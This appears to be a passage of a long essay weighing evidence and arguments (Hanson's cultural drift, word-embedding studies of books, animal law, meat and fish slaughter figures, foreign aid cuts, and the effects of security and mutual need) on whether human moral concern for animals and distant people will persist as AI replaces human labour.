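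The weakest step is from "values that spread" to "values that ignore others". Vallinder (2023), in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, describes how competition between groups drove the rise of large-scale cooperation. A tribe whose members look after each other can defeat or outgrow one whose members don't, so selection can favour concern for many people. Hanson allows for this, saying that if mobs or governments punish those who break a norm, selection will favour people who please the mob or the government. But hens can't join a group or help it win, so selection among groups could produce deep loyalty among humans without putting groups that cage hens at a disadvantage.

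A second doubt is that Hanson's prediction of values openly aimed at reproduction depends on surroundings so varied that calculating about descendants works better than relying on feeling. Natural selection has given most parents a love of their children that involves no such calculation. If feelings of that kind keep working well enough, people may go on caring about others for their own sake, even though such feelings survive only because they help lineages spread.

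Hanson also concedes that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them the behaviour that maximises reproduction happens to serve other values too, but he expects it to be hard to stay in one for long. He sees no real escape except to stop values from evolving altogether, which would take a strong government covering the whole civilisation. He doesn't think this is worth doing, because a civilisation that held on to its old values in a changing universe might slowly decay.

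### Cultures that drift

In his later writing, Hanson worries about too little selection. *Our Big Oops* starts from the premise that people owe their success to copying one another, and that natural selection among cultures used to remove the bad habits they copied. Such selection works only if cultures are varied and failing ones die out quickly enough. How quickly they must die out depends on how fast their surroundings change and how fast cultures change for internal reasons.

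Hanson thinks these conditions held three centuries ago. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures lived largely apart and were often tested by war, famine and disease. The human population took about a thousand years to double. Since then, a few hundred national cultures have replaced the peasant ones, and a single elite culture now spans the world. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years. Cultures hardly ever die, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson concludes that shared norms have probably been drifting in ways that make cultures less likely to last, and he cites low fertility as the clearest case. He exempts technology and business practice, because a single firm can try something new and fail.

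Moral concern may be especially liable to drift because norms like "give weight to every sentient being" are very abstract. People can't see an abstract norm, so they have to infer it from what others do, and as Hanson points out in *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, they don't all infer the same thing. A child who sees her mother choose cage-free eggs may conclude that hens matter, that these eggs taste better, or that the family can afford them.

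None of this shows which way concern will go. In Hanson's account, part of the drift is a random walk. If concern for animals starts 10 steps above zero and moves one step up or down each year with equal probability, then after 100 years it is as likely to have risen as to have fallen. But the chance that it has touched zero by then is about 32%, and over 10,000 years the chance is about 92%. Concern that nothing holds in place will therefore almost certainly vanish at some time, though it may well come back later.

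Hanson also expects some predictable drift back towards human nature and the habits of foragers, as the pressures that made people into farmers relax. The effect on hens is again unclear. He lists selfishness among the traits that culture may have been suppressing, but he also associates forager life with less war and dominance.

The argument has puzzled even sympathetic readers. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that when a fertile culture replaces a dwindling one, selection is working as it should, so the only losers are people attached to the dwindling culture. Hanson replied that this attachment was his point, and that Romans who liked Roman culture should have wanted to stop Christian culture from replacing it. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with him, calls the argument circular, because modern people want to save their values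 from natural selection, but resisting natural selection is supposedly what endangers those values. In Hanson's sense, a "maladaptive" norm is one that tends to die out, though it may be admirable, so a culture that ruined itself by being kind to animals would count as a failure.

### Where selection and drift pull apart

Selection pushes values towards whatever spreads, most strongly when many groups compete. When groups don't compete, values drift, and much of this drift has no direction. Someone who fears selection has a reason to want a world government that limits competition, but on Hanson's account such a government would let culture drift. The remedies he considers for drift include breaking the world into many insular groups and bringing back poverty, war and disease, though he calls the drawbacks severe. These remedies would also strengthen the selection that threatens unrewarded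 kindness.

Hanson reconciles the two by putting them in sequence. Drift lowers fertility, the world's population and economy shrink, and then small religious groups that keep having children take over. He says groups such as the Amish have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group of one million would pass eight billion in 260 years if nothing slowed it down. The winners would then grow rich and peaceful, merge into a new world culture and begin to drift too. If this cycle repeats, concern for outsiders might fade and revive many times, and selection would never have the thousands of generations it needs to take full effect.

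The sequence depends on children keeping their parents' values, which they often don't. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* mentions that by some counts about 10% of Americans descend from the Puritans of the *Mayflower*, another insular and fertile group. Most of these descendants are not Puritans. Hanson's forecast also assumes that people will do nothing effective about falling fertility for a century or more, and that innovation will fail as populations shrink. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, doubt the second assumption because universities and other specialised institutions now produce much of the innovation that once came from having large numbers of people.

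### Change with no moral facts to track

Hanson was replying to Huemer, who holds that values across the world have become more liberal because people have gradually discovered moral truths by intuition. As a moral realist, Huemer can expect careful thought to correct people's moral mistakes. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the historical record fits anti-realism better than Huemer allows.

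Scott Alexander's dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) shows how easily people can mistake a trend for the discovery of an objective truth. Important men in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear ties, but nobody concludes that ties are objectively correct. Clothes have become plainer almost everywhere, perhaps because ornate clothes stopped signalling wealth once the middle class could afford them. One speaker adds that a European in 1750 could have looked back on three centuries of conquest and concluded that history was moving towards a moral truth, namely that colonialism was right.

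If there are no moral facts, nothing outside human beings corrects a society that stops caring about hens, or one that comes to care about them more than we do. Anti-realism therefore removes a guarantee about how concern will change, but it doesn't imply that concern will fade or grow.

People might still keep each other's values within bounds, because they share a nature. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that whether human values converge is an empirical question, separate from whether moral facts exist. An anti-realist can hold that all humans would reach the same ideals after a certain kind of reflection, while a realist can hold that one set of values is true even if human values are too different ever to converge. Alexander's sceptic ends up close to the first position, suggesting that care for others may always have been the disposition that would win if all else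 were equal, and that this condition has only recently been met.

Even a fairly weak disposition of this kind could keep concern from fading away, provided that it is permanent and favors concern. Suppose that concern in the random walk still moves up or down one step each year, but that human nature also pulls it a tenth of the way back to its usual level. Without the pull, the typical distance from that level grows with the square root of time, to 10 steps after 100 years and 100 steps after 10,000. With the pull, it settles at about 2.3 steps. If the usual level is 10 steps above zero, concern will rarely come close to vanishing.

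Neither condition is certain. As Alexander's sceptic says, xenophobia is a human drive as well as compassion, and people cultivate whichever is useful to them. She thinks Southern planters built a whole value system on xenophobia because cotton was profitable. The usual level of concern for hens might also be close to zero, and today's sympathy a temporary rise. Human nature may also change. Hanson expects our distant descendants to redesign their minds and bodies, and a disposition shared by today's humans would then no longer keep anyone's concern stable.

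### From "not guaranteed" to "likely to fade"

These arguments show that concern for others is not guaranteed to persist, which is a much weaker claim than that it will probably decline. A person who was 99% sure that her descendants would care about hens should be less sure after reading Branwen and Hanson. But if concern follows a random walk that is as likely to rise as to fall, she has no reason to expect a decline.

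To predict decline, she would need to identify a force that weakens concern more than other forces sustain it. Only Hanson's selection argument describes a lasting force of this kind, and selection is slow unless lineages differ greatly in fertility. If carers have 1% fewer children, as assumed above, and start as half of the population, they would still be 49% of it after a century.

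## What books, laws and behaviour show

If moral concern has widened over the past two centuries, it should show in what people wrote, what they outlawed, and how they treated strangers and animals. Researchers have looked for evidence in millions of digitised books, with conflicting results. One team found growing concern for people, animals and the environment, but an economist who used much of the same material found that the language of universal morality had become rarer.

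### The company that words keep

*Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) examines 84 English words for beings and things that people might care about, 14 in each of six categories: family ("sister"), the ingroup ("neighbour"), outgroups ("invader"), marginalised people ("pauper"), animals ("pig") and the environment ("river").

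Their method depends on word embeddings. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and adjusts the vectors until words that occur in similar contexts point in similar directions. "Fork" ends up near "knife" and far from "sky". Leach and colleagues used embeddings that other researchers had trained separately on English books from each decade. They gave each of the 84 words a score for every decade from the 1830s to the 1990s:

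score = average similarity to concern words − average similarity to indifference words.

The 18 concern words include "care", "help" and "sympathy", and the 11 indifference words include "apathy" and "neglected". Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways. If "pig" has an average similarity of 0.20 to the concern words and 0.15 to the indifference words, its raw score is 0.05. The researchers then rescaled each decade's scores by their standard deviation.

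Scores rose overall, with a slope of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.18). If this slope is in standard deviations of both score and time, as is usual, the typical word's score rose by about 0.4 of a standard deviation in 160 years, which is a modest change. Averaged over the whole period, family words scored about two standard deviations higher than outgroup words. Leach and colleagues plot a line for each of the six categories but don't report separate slopes, so they give no figure for the rise for animals.

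Singer's account of the expanding circle implies that concern should grow most for beings at the margins, because people already cared about those at the centre. Alternatively, concern might grow about equally for everyone as societies become richer and safer. Leach and colleagues found some support for each view. When they compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring words regardless of category, they found no difference in how fast the scores rose. But scores for words about marginalised people rose faster than scores for words about family and the ingroup, by 0.25 (0.02 to 0.47), and by the end of the period they were about as high as those for ingroup words. The lower end of that interval is close to zero, so the evidence that concern grew faster at the margins is fairly weak. Without the marginalised group, the overall slope falls to 0.08 but remains above zero.

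The general rise remained after several checks. Writers also came to use more positive words about the same beings, but adjusting for this only reduced the slope to 0.09. The rise also remained after adjusting for how often each word appeared, and a smaller set of words showed similar trends in fiction and in a separate collection of American texts.

The meaning of a higher score is less clear. An embedding records which words occur near each other, but little of what the writer was asserting. "Nobody cares about the cow" links the cow to concern, while "she wept over the neglected cow" links it to indifference. "Concerning" is on the list of concern words, although writers often use it to mean "about". The animal words include "bear", which is also a common verb. Only four of the 14 ("chicken", "cow", "pig" and "fish") name commonly farmed animals.

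The scores seem to measure how much writers talk about caring for a being. They are related to moral concern but are only weak evidence of what writers would give up for that being. Over the whole period, animals scored higher on average (0.62) than marginalised people (0.29), yet hardly anyone would conclude that English-speaking societies gave more weight to animals than to marginalised people.

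### How often writers use moral words

Jetter (2024), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, a discussion paper, counted words in about 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000. The books are in American English, British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. He used a standard dictionary of moral terms, which professional translators adapted for the other languages, and calculated for each year

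net universalism = % of words that are universal − % of words that are communal.

The universal words are about care, harm and fairness, which can apply to anybody, while the communal words are about loyalty and authority, which bind people to a particular group. In all six languages, net universalism was two to three standard deviations lower in the 1990s than in the first decade of the 1800s.

A fall of that size is smaller than it sounds, because a standard deviation here is only the typical variation in the yearly figure over two centuries. In American English, universal words fell from 0.39% of all words to 0.33%, while communal words rose from 0.65% to 0.72%. The index therefore fell from −0.26 to −0.39, a change of 13 words in every 10,000. Universal words became less common in all six languages. Communal words became more common in four, but stayed roughly level in German and Italian.

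After this decline, net universalism rose in American English, British English, French and Italian from some point in the second half of the 20th century. Jetter suggests that commentators feel the circle is expanding because this rise happened in their lifetimes. Someone who looked only at the years since 1950 could agree with Pinker about the direction of change, but would have less reason to call it a long historical trend.

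Jetter's index also has problems. The sentence "the law must protect every foreigner" counts as communal because it contains two communal words ("law" and "foreigner") and only one universal word ("protect"). "We killed them in the war" contains two universal words, "killed" and "war", because the index classes both under harm. "War" is the most common universal word in both kinds of English. The communal list also includes "group", "status", "position" and "control", which might become more common simply because people write more official and technical prose.

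Jetter partly answers this worry. He found a similar long-term fall in fiction alone, in a smaller random sample of books, and after removing the three most common universal words. These checks make it less likely that a few odd words or the growth of scientific publishing produced the result. They don't show that communal words express less concern for outsiders.

Jetter also tested whether reasoning widens moral concern, using causal words such as "because" as a sign of reasoning. In years when causal words became more common, so did both kinds of moral word, but net universalism fell. Jetter concludes that reason may encourage loyalty to one's group as well as concern for everyone. This is weak evidence against Singer's escalator. The two kinds of moral word rose with causal words at almost the same rate (coefficients of 0.614 and 0.611), so net universalism seems to have fallen mainly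 because communal words were more common to begin with. The printed causal and communal lists also share "obey", "control" and "permit", which creates some correlation automatically, although Jetter reports no overlap between his English lists. Other causal words, such as "make" and "use", have little to do with impartial argument.

### Why both results can hold

Leach and colleagues measured which words appear near each other, whereas Jetter measured how common certain words are. For example, writers might use caring words 100 times in a million words of English from 1830, 10 of them near a word for strangers. In a million words from 1990, they might use caring words only 80 times, but 20 of them near a word for strangers. Caring words would have become a fifth less common, but the share of them near a word for strangers would have risen from 10% to 25%.

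Other research suggests this is more than a theoretical possibility. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues estimated how strongly Americans associated thousands of concepts with morality in each decade from the 1850s to the 2000s. A word's frequency was almost unrelated to the strength of its moral associations (a correlation of 0.08). They also found that supernatural beings such as gods and ghosts lost moral relevance over the period, which fits Branwen's account of what happened to the gods. However, a concept can be morally relevant without being something people care about. "Killing", for example, is highly relevant because people think killing is wrong.

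The two studies of books also use mostly different words. Both the concern list and the universal list include "care", "caring", "compassion" and "sympathy", but the universal list adds dozens of terms for violence, rights and equality. Leach and colleagues compare concern with indifference, while Jetter compares universal morality with loyalty and authority. People could become both less indifferent to strangers and more attached to their own nation.

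Only Leach and colleagues included animals. Jetter's index doesn't measure concern for animals, so its fall isn't evidence that people care less about them.

Neither study can establish what most people thought, because for much of the period many people wrote nothing that a library would keep. Both studies rely mainly on the Google Books collection, in which an influential novel may count for no more than an obscure sermon. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* turned readers against slavery largely by describing it, and a description can arouse concern without using words like "compassion". Leach and colleagues point out that where researchers could compare embeddings with surveys over time, the match was not strong. Both studies end around 2000, so they cannot record any change that came with social media or the politics of the past decade.

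### What the law protects

Laws are in one way better evidence than books, because people who break them can be punished. Ireland's parliament passed a law against cruelty to horses and sheep in 1635. Britain protected cattle in 1822, extended the protection to dogs, bulls and bears in 1835, and regulated experiments on animals in 1876. In 1999 the European Union banned conventional battery cages for laying hens from 2012. Germany and France banned the killing of unwanted male chicks from 2022. Europe had no equivalent laws in 1600, so these are good evidence that concern for some animals has grown.

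Many animal protection laws cover less than their titles suggest. The European ban on battery cages still allows cages with extra space and fittings. The US Humane Slaughter Act of 1958 leaves out poultry. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture excluded birds, mice and rats from the Animal Welfare Act, although they are the vast majority of animals in American laboratories. Species Unite's *Fish Farming Has More Than Doubled in the Last Twelve Years*, a campaign group's summary of research led by Alison Mood, reports that 70 to 72% of farmed fish have no legal protection. Fewer than 1% have species-specific protection at slaughter. Legislators have mostly protected animals that people like, or that few businesses depend on, and have done much less for those people kill in the largest numbers.

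Governments and courts also undo protections. Catalonia's ban on bullfighting took effect in 2012, and Spain's Constitutional Court overturned it in 2016. A much larger reversal took place in Japan. In 675 the Emperor Tenmu, a devout Buddhist, banned eating meat, except for fish and wild animals. The ban weakened after Portuguese and Dutch missionaries arrived, and the Tokugawa government restored it in 1687. But after 1868 a new government that wanted to learn from the West encouraged people to eat meat, and the taboo soon died out.

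The Japanese taboo had survived, on and off, for almost 1,200 years, so anyone living near its end might reasonably have expected it to last. Religious ideas about purity probably explain much of the taboo, which makes it an imperfect example of concern for animals. But animals still lost a real protection because people's incentives and models changed, without any discovery that animals could not suffer. Chronologies of animal law tend to record new protections and miss old ones that lapse, so there may be other cases like this.

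A government can also protect animals while it persecutes people. Nazi Germany passed a national animal protection law in 1933, the year it began to strip Jews of their rights. Whatever the motives for that law, it is a reason not to treat the moral circle as a single thing that grows or shrinks all at once. A country's record on animals is a poor guide to how it will treat foreigners or minorities.

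### What people eat

Laws restrict how people treat animals, but the number of animals killed depends on what people buy. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization has counted slaughtered land animals since 1961. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* shows that this annual count rose continuously for 60 years and reached 83 billion in 2022, about ten animals for every person alive. The count excludes male chicks that the egg industry kills soon after they hatch.

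Fish are more numerous but harder to count, because governments record their weight, not their number. Researchers divide the total weight of each species by the typical weight of one fish, so their estimates have wide ranges. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* gives a latest estimate of 130 billion for 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. The annual number grew about ninefold between 1990 and 2019. Fishcount also estimates that people caught 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019, and turned about half of them into fishmeal and oil.

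Part of the growth in these numbers is due to there being more people, which says nothing about concern. But the average diet has changed as well. According to Sentient Media's *how many chickens are killed*, an article from an advocacy news outlet, the average person eats almost twice as much meat as in the mid-20th century. Chicken accounts for nearly all of the increase, rising from 2.86 kg per person in 1961 to 16.96 kg in 2021. *From pork to poultry*, which draws on FAO data, similarly reports that people eat about six times as much chicken as their grandparents did, and twice as much pork. World population grew by a factor of about 2.6 over those sixty years, so total chicken consumption grew by a factor of about 15:

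5.9 (chicken per person) × 2.6 (people) ≈ 15.

If people had kept the diet of 1961, population growth alone would have brought the factor only to 2.6.

The switch to chicken also increases the number of animals killed per kilogram of meat. If a cow provides 250 kg of meat and a chicken 2 kg, it takes 125 chickens to replace one cow. People may switch because chicken is cheaper, or to protect their hearts or the climate. They can increase the number of animals killed without eating more meat or intending to treat animals differently.

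People who eat no meat are too few to offset this. The share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has barely moved since 1999. Change can be faster in a small country. In a 2015 survey in Israel, 8% of people called themselves vegetarian and another 5% vegan, compared with 2.5% vegetarian in 2010. But even a large rise in vegetarianism may not reduce total meat consumption. If 6% of a population gives up meat and everyone else eats 10% more, consumption rises by about 3% (0.94 × 1.10 = 1.034).

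These figures count against one version of the argument that wealth will make people kind. The world became much richer after 1961, and the average person came to eat more meat. The argument that people will be altruistic when it is cheap may still hold at far higher incomes, where the price difference between caged and cage-free eggs becomes trivial, but dietary trends over the past sixty years don't support it.

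### Attitude, law and total harm

Animal welfare researchers sometimes measure the size of a problem by multiplying three quantities:

total harm = number of animals × how long they suffer × how badly they suffer.

A law that bans cages affects how badly each animal suffers, while changes in diet and population affect how many animals are kept. Suppose a country bans cages and this halves how badly its hens suffer. If people then eat three times as many eggs from the same kind of hen, total harm rises by half, even though public attitudes and the law have both moved in the hens' favour.

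Something like this may have happened on a global scale. The number of farmed fish grew nine-fold between 1990 and 2019, so total harm would have risen unless the average fish came to suffer at most a ninth as much. Such an improvement is very unlikely, given how few farmed fish have any legal protection. For land animals, conditions may well have worsened on average. Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* notes that factory farms now hold most of the world's farmed animals, and that farmers commonly castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic.

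The rise in the number of animals killed does not show that people have come to care less. Nobody can observe how many animals farmers would have killed without the animal movement, and the number might have been even higher. Most people also never chose between a few animals kept well and many kept badly. They bought more meat as it became cheaper, and the total is the sum of billions of such purchases. The gap between how Californians vote and how they shop also exists worldwide, except that no electorate can vote on how all the world's hens should live.

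The figures are strong evidence against the most demanding of the four claims, that concern will govern what people do. Over several decades of the 20th century, Leach and colleagues' scores and the FAO's slaughter figures both generally rose. Someone who predicted how chickens would be treated from what English writers said about caring would have got the direction wrong.

### Aid to people in other countries

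Foreign aid is a useful test of concern for distant people because governments record it every year. They give this aid, called official development assistance, to poorer countries as grants or cheap loans. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the figures for its 34 main donors.

Official aid grew by 32.7% after inflation between 2019 and 2023, then fell by 6.1% in 2024. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), it fell by a further 23.1% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, to $174.3 billion. DevelopmentAid's *International aid fell sharply in 2025, says OECD* (2026) reports that this was 0.26% of the donors' combined national income, down from 0.34% a year earlier. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the United Nations target of 0.7%. The 1% that a modest altruist might give is almost four times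 the current share, though these figures exclude private donations.

The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that aid will fall by another 6.9% in 2026, on a slightly different measure, and will be 9.9% below its 2025 level by 2028. On that measure, aid in 2026 would be about 35% below its 2023 level, after three years of cuts. The OECD projects that aid for malaria control will fall by up to 59.6% between 2024 and 2026.

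Donors cut aid even though their economies grew by 1.7% in 2025. In 2020, during the pandemic, their economies shrank by 4.1% and aid rose by 4.0%. If donors had kept giving the same share of their income, aid would have risen by 1.4% in 2026. The OECD attributes the cuts to pressure on budgets, international tension, defence spending and the wish to spend more on priorities at home. Only the last implies that governments give foreigners less weight than before, but the others suggest that aid is among the first things governments cut when something else seems urgent.

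Still, the United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounts for three-quarters of the 2025 fall. The other donors together cut theirs by only about 8 or 9%, and eight countries increased their aid. One government's change of policy is poor evidence that people across the rich world care less about others, or even that Americans do, since they may not have been thinking about aid when they voted.

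For much the same reason, the earlier growth is poor evidence of widening concern. Part of it was a response to the pandemic and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and governments may have wanted to protect themselves as well as to help. In 2025, donor countries and the European Union's institutions gave Ukraine $44.9 billion, compared with $28.1 billion for all the least developed countries combined. About 13% of aid was spent inside the donor countries on housing refugees, which the rules let governments count as aid.

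## What makes people care, and whether those causes will last

Foreign aid grew up to 2023, but that growth was a poor guide to later years because some of its causes, such as the pandemic, were temporary. Longer trends in moral concern may also fail to continue, depending on what caused them and whether advanced AI leaves those causes in place. People may care about outsiders because they feel safe, or treat outsiders well because they need them. They may also learn as children whom to care about, and care less when caring requires more sacrifice.

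### Safety as a precondition

Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so growing it only in dangerous water is better than always growing it. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, think that human hostility to outsiders works in a similar way. Their argument is roughly this:

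1. For most of prehistory, strangers could bring violence, disease and competition for scarce food.
2. Strangers were sometimes useful as trading partners, spouses or allies, so a group that was always hostile to them missed out.
3. Natural selection therefore favoured a flexible morality, which narrows when people grow up among signs of threat and can widen when they don't.

Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning it is likely to spread and last only where people have escaped harsh conditions. But safety alone doesn't guarantee it. The British campaign against slavery also needed cheap printing, widespread literacy, free expression and a government that responded to public opinion.

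On this account concern should shrink when threats return, or when people merely believe that they have. Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution left people too ready to believe it. Suppose that trusting a dangerous stranger costs 100 times as much as missing a chance to trade with a harmless one. If p is the probability that the stranger is dangerous, suspicion pays whenever

100p > 1 − p,

which means whenever p is above about 1%. Political leaders can exploit this bias. A manual for schoolteachers in Nazi Germany told them to teach the golden rule, but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Singer took the spread of the golden rule as evidence that reasoning widens concern, yet the Nazis could keep the rule and simply restrict who it covered.

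### How good the evidence on safety is

In the best-known surveys on security and values, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart asked people to choose the most important goals for their country from a list of four: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He called people who chose the first two materialists and people who chose the last two postmaterialists. In six West European countries around 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 14 to 1 among people over 65, but the two groups were about equal among those who had grown up after the war. Later surveys found that the younger generations did not become materialists as they aged. This suggests that security in childhood has a lasting effect on people's values. If so, a new period of insecurity would do most of its damage through its effect on the children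 who grew up in it. But someone can value free speech highly and still not care about foreigners or animals.

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, measured concern more directly. They recruited 6,665 people through 41 universities and asked them to place 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, villains, animals and plants, in one of four zones, from the inner circle of moral concern (3 points) to outside the moral boundary (0 points). Scores could range from 0 to 90, and the average was 46. People had smaller moral circles if they trusted others less, thought their society was breaking down, or believed wealth was very unequal. Actual income inequality made no difference, which fits the idea that perceived conditions matter more than real ones.

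Only about 4% of the variation in scores was between countries, however. Since individual scores had a standard deviation of 13.2 points, a typical country's average differed from the overall average by only about

13.2 × √0.04 ≈ 2.6 points.

Nearly all the variation was among people in the same country. The participants were on average under 22 and were recruited through universities, so the study probably missed most people who live with serious insecurity and may understate the effect of insecurity. It also can't show whether distrust narrows a person's concern or whether people who care little about others assume that others are the same.

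An experiment can separate the two. Napier, Huang and colleagues, in *Superheroes for change*, asked people to imagine having a superpower, either being immune to physical harm or being able to fly. Conservatives who imagined being immune to harm then expressed more socially progressive attitudes than conservatives who imagined flying. Liberals' attitudes did not change, according to Pacific Standard's *How Fear of a Physical Threat Can Foster Social Conservatism*. In the second of the two studies, which had only 128 participants, the conservatives became less resistant to change but no less accepting of inequality. So feeling safe may make some people more relaxed about social change without making them care more about outsiders.

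Claims about disease have held up less well. Buchanan and Powell rely partly on a cross-cultural correlation between infectious disease and loyalty to one's own group. Some psychologists explain this correlation by a mental system that makes people wary of anyone who might infect them. In a key experiment, people who had recently been ill paid more attention to faces with signs of disease. *Preregistered Direct Replication of "Sick Body, Vigilant Mind"* repeated the experiment with 402 people and found no such effect. According to a summary by the medical education site Omnicuris, a 2026 meta-analysis found that people who feel prone to infection are not significantly more prejudiced against outsiders, though disgust at germs may still contribute to prejudice. A related claim, that conservatives react more strongly to threatening images than liberals do, also failed in the three replications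 described in *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats*.

The broad historical claim has better support than these psychological details. Buchanan and Powell cite research linking severe economic downturns to more racist and xenophobic behaviour, and the collapse of institutions to greater distrust between groups. Safety probably has something to do with how people treat foreigners.

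Hens pose no threat to people, so fear of dangerous outsiders can't explain why people neglect them, and removing that fear need not end the neglect. Buchanan and Powell point out that reforms in the treatment of animals began mainly in societies that had become rich and secure. They find this especially encouraging because the pressure came from people who were not the victims. But growing wealth also paid for factory farms, so security seems to give people time to think about hens without giving them much reason to spare them.

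AI could strengthen this cause by making people richer and healthier, or weaken it through war or mass unemployment. It could also lead people to feel and act as if they were threatened, even if they were safer than any population before them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to speed up cultural evolution, so that polarising stories and absolutist ideologies become more persuasive faster than societies learn to resist them.

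Sauer, a philosopher at Utrecht University, objects in *Butchering Benevolence* that a morality that depends on good conditions will fail in bad ones, where it matters most. He would rather build institutions that work regardless of how people feel. A ban on cages can protect hens even when a recession makes voters less sympathetic. But someone has to keep enforcing the ban, and governments may do less for others once they no longer depend on the people who ask them to help.

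### Being needed

States have treated their citizens better partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need produced much of the better treatment that people credit to democracy. Countries such as South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their people to compete, and became democracies about two generations later. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

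None of this requires moral concern, since a state may educate children only because they will later pay taxes. Some of what looks like a widening moral circle may therefore be good treatment given in return for something useful.

Dealing with people for mutual benefit may also produce norms of fairness. Buchanan and Powell describe experiments by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money with a stranger and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets tended to make much fairer offers than people from societies without them, even though the game was anonymous and they wouldn't deal with the stranger again. Markets may have taught them to be fair even when it didn't pay. But such experiments can't show how long the norm would survive if people no longer needed to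 trade with each other.

AI might end firms' and governments' need for people. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms mostly serve people because people earn and spend money. If AI systems do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human workers will lose to firms that don't. Most people will then lose their wages and their power as consumers. Governments will get their revenue from AI companies, and could use AI to replace officials, police and soldiers who might have refused an order. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

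Redistribution would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues think that paying everyone an income would leave people dependent on a government that had little need of them. At present a government depends on its citizens' taxes, but it would need its citizens much less if its revenue came from AI.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a similar argument from the blunter premise that states and companies look after people only because people bring in money or can threaten their power. AI that replaces labour would weaken both reasons. Drago is more cautious in an interview on the Limitless Podcast, saying that the powerful won't necessarily stop caring about people if they lose the incentive to.

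Both versions assume that AI will keep improving until it replaces human workers instead of just making them more productive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that scenarios of this type share. If people are still needed for even a modest share of important work, they will keep some of their bargaining power.

### What oil states suggest

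Some governments already rely largely on money that their citizens don't earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. If governments and citizens treat each other well because they need each other, we would expect rentier states to treat their citizens badly.

Many governments that live off natural resources neglect their people, but there are large exceptions. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, kept the same autocrat for decades, and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the money.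 Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's rulers to win support by providing public services.

Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and the country ranks near the top of the world in human development. According to Drago and Laine, the Norwegian state gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. Yet almost three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day, so dependence on resources doesn't determine how a government treats people. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, while Congo has suffered long conflicts, and most of the mineral wealth that Drago and Laine mention is still in the ground. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic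 after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not.

This is only partly encouraging for countries that are already democratic. Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources and still needs nurses, engineers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost nobody. Drago and Laine also doubt that Oman's route would remain available. A ruler who gives in to a threat of revolt can change his mind later, and one with AI surveillance and armed drones might have no revolt to fear. Oil also runs out, unlike AI, so an oil state has some reason to train its people for other work.

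### People who produce nothing

An obvious reply is that welfare states already support millions of people they don't need, so they don't help only those who bring in money. The average OECD country spends nearly 8% of its GDP on public pensions, though most pensioners have stopped working. Governments also pay for the care of people too severely disabled to ever hold a job.

Pensioners are a weaker example than people with severe lifelong disabilities, because pensioners vote in large numbers and workers who expect to grow old have a selfish reason to keep pensions generous. People with severe lifelong disabilities have much less leverage, so their care is good evidence that many voters and officials act on more than self-interest. Still, most of the people who insist on that care are relatives and fellow citizens whom the state needs. In an economy run by AI, nearly everyone might need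 support, with few workers the state needs left to speak for them.

Supporting people who don't work should be easy to afford. Imagine a country of 100 people in which 60 work and produce 100 units each, and the other 40 receive 50 units each. Supporting those 40 takes 2,000 of the 6,000 units produced, or a third. Now suppose that AI does all the work and produces ten times as much. Giving all 100 people a full worker's income of 100 units would take 10,000 of 60,000 units, or a sixth. The owners of the AI could support everyone by giving up half as large a share of output as the workers did. The argument from cheap altruism implies that slight concern would be enough for this, but under the mutual-need account, nobody has had to rely on even slight concern at this scale before.

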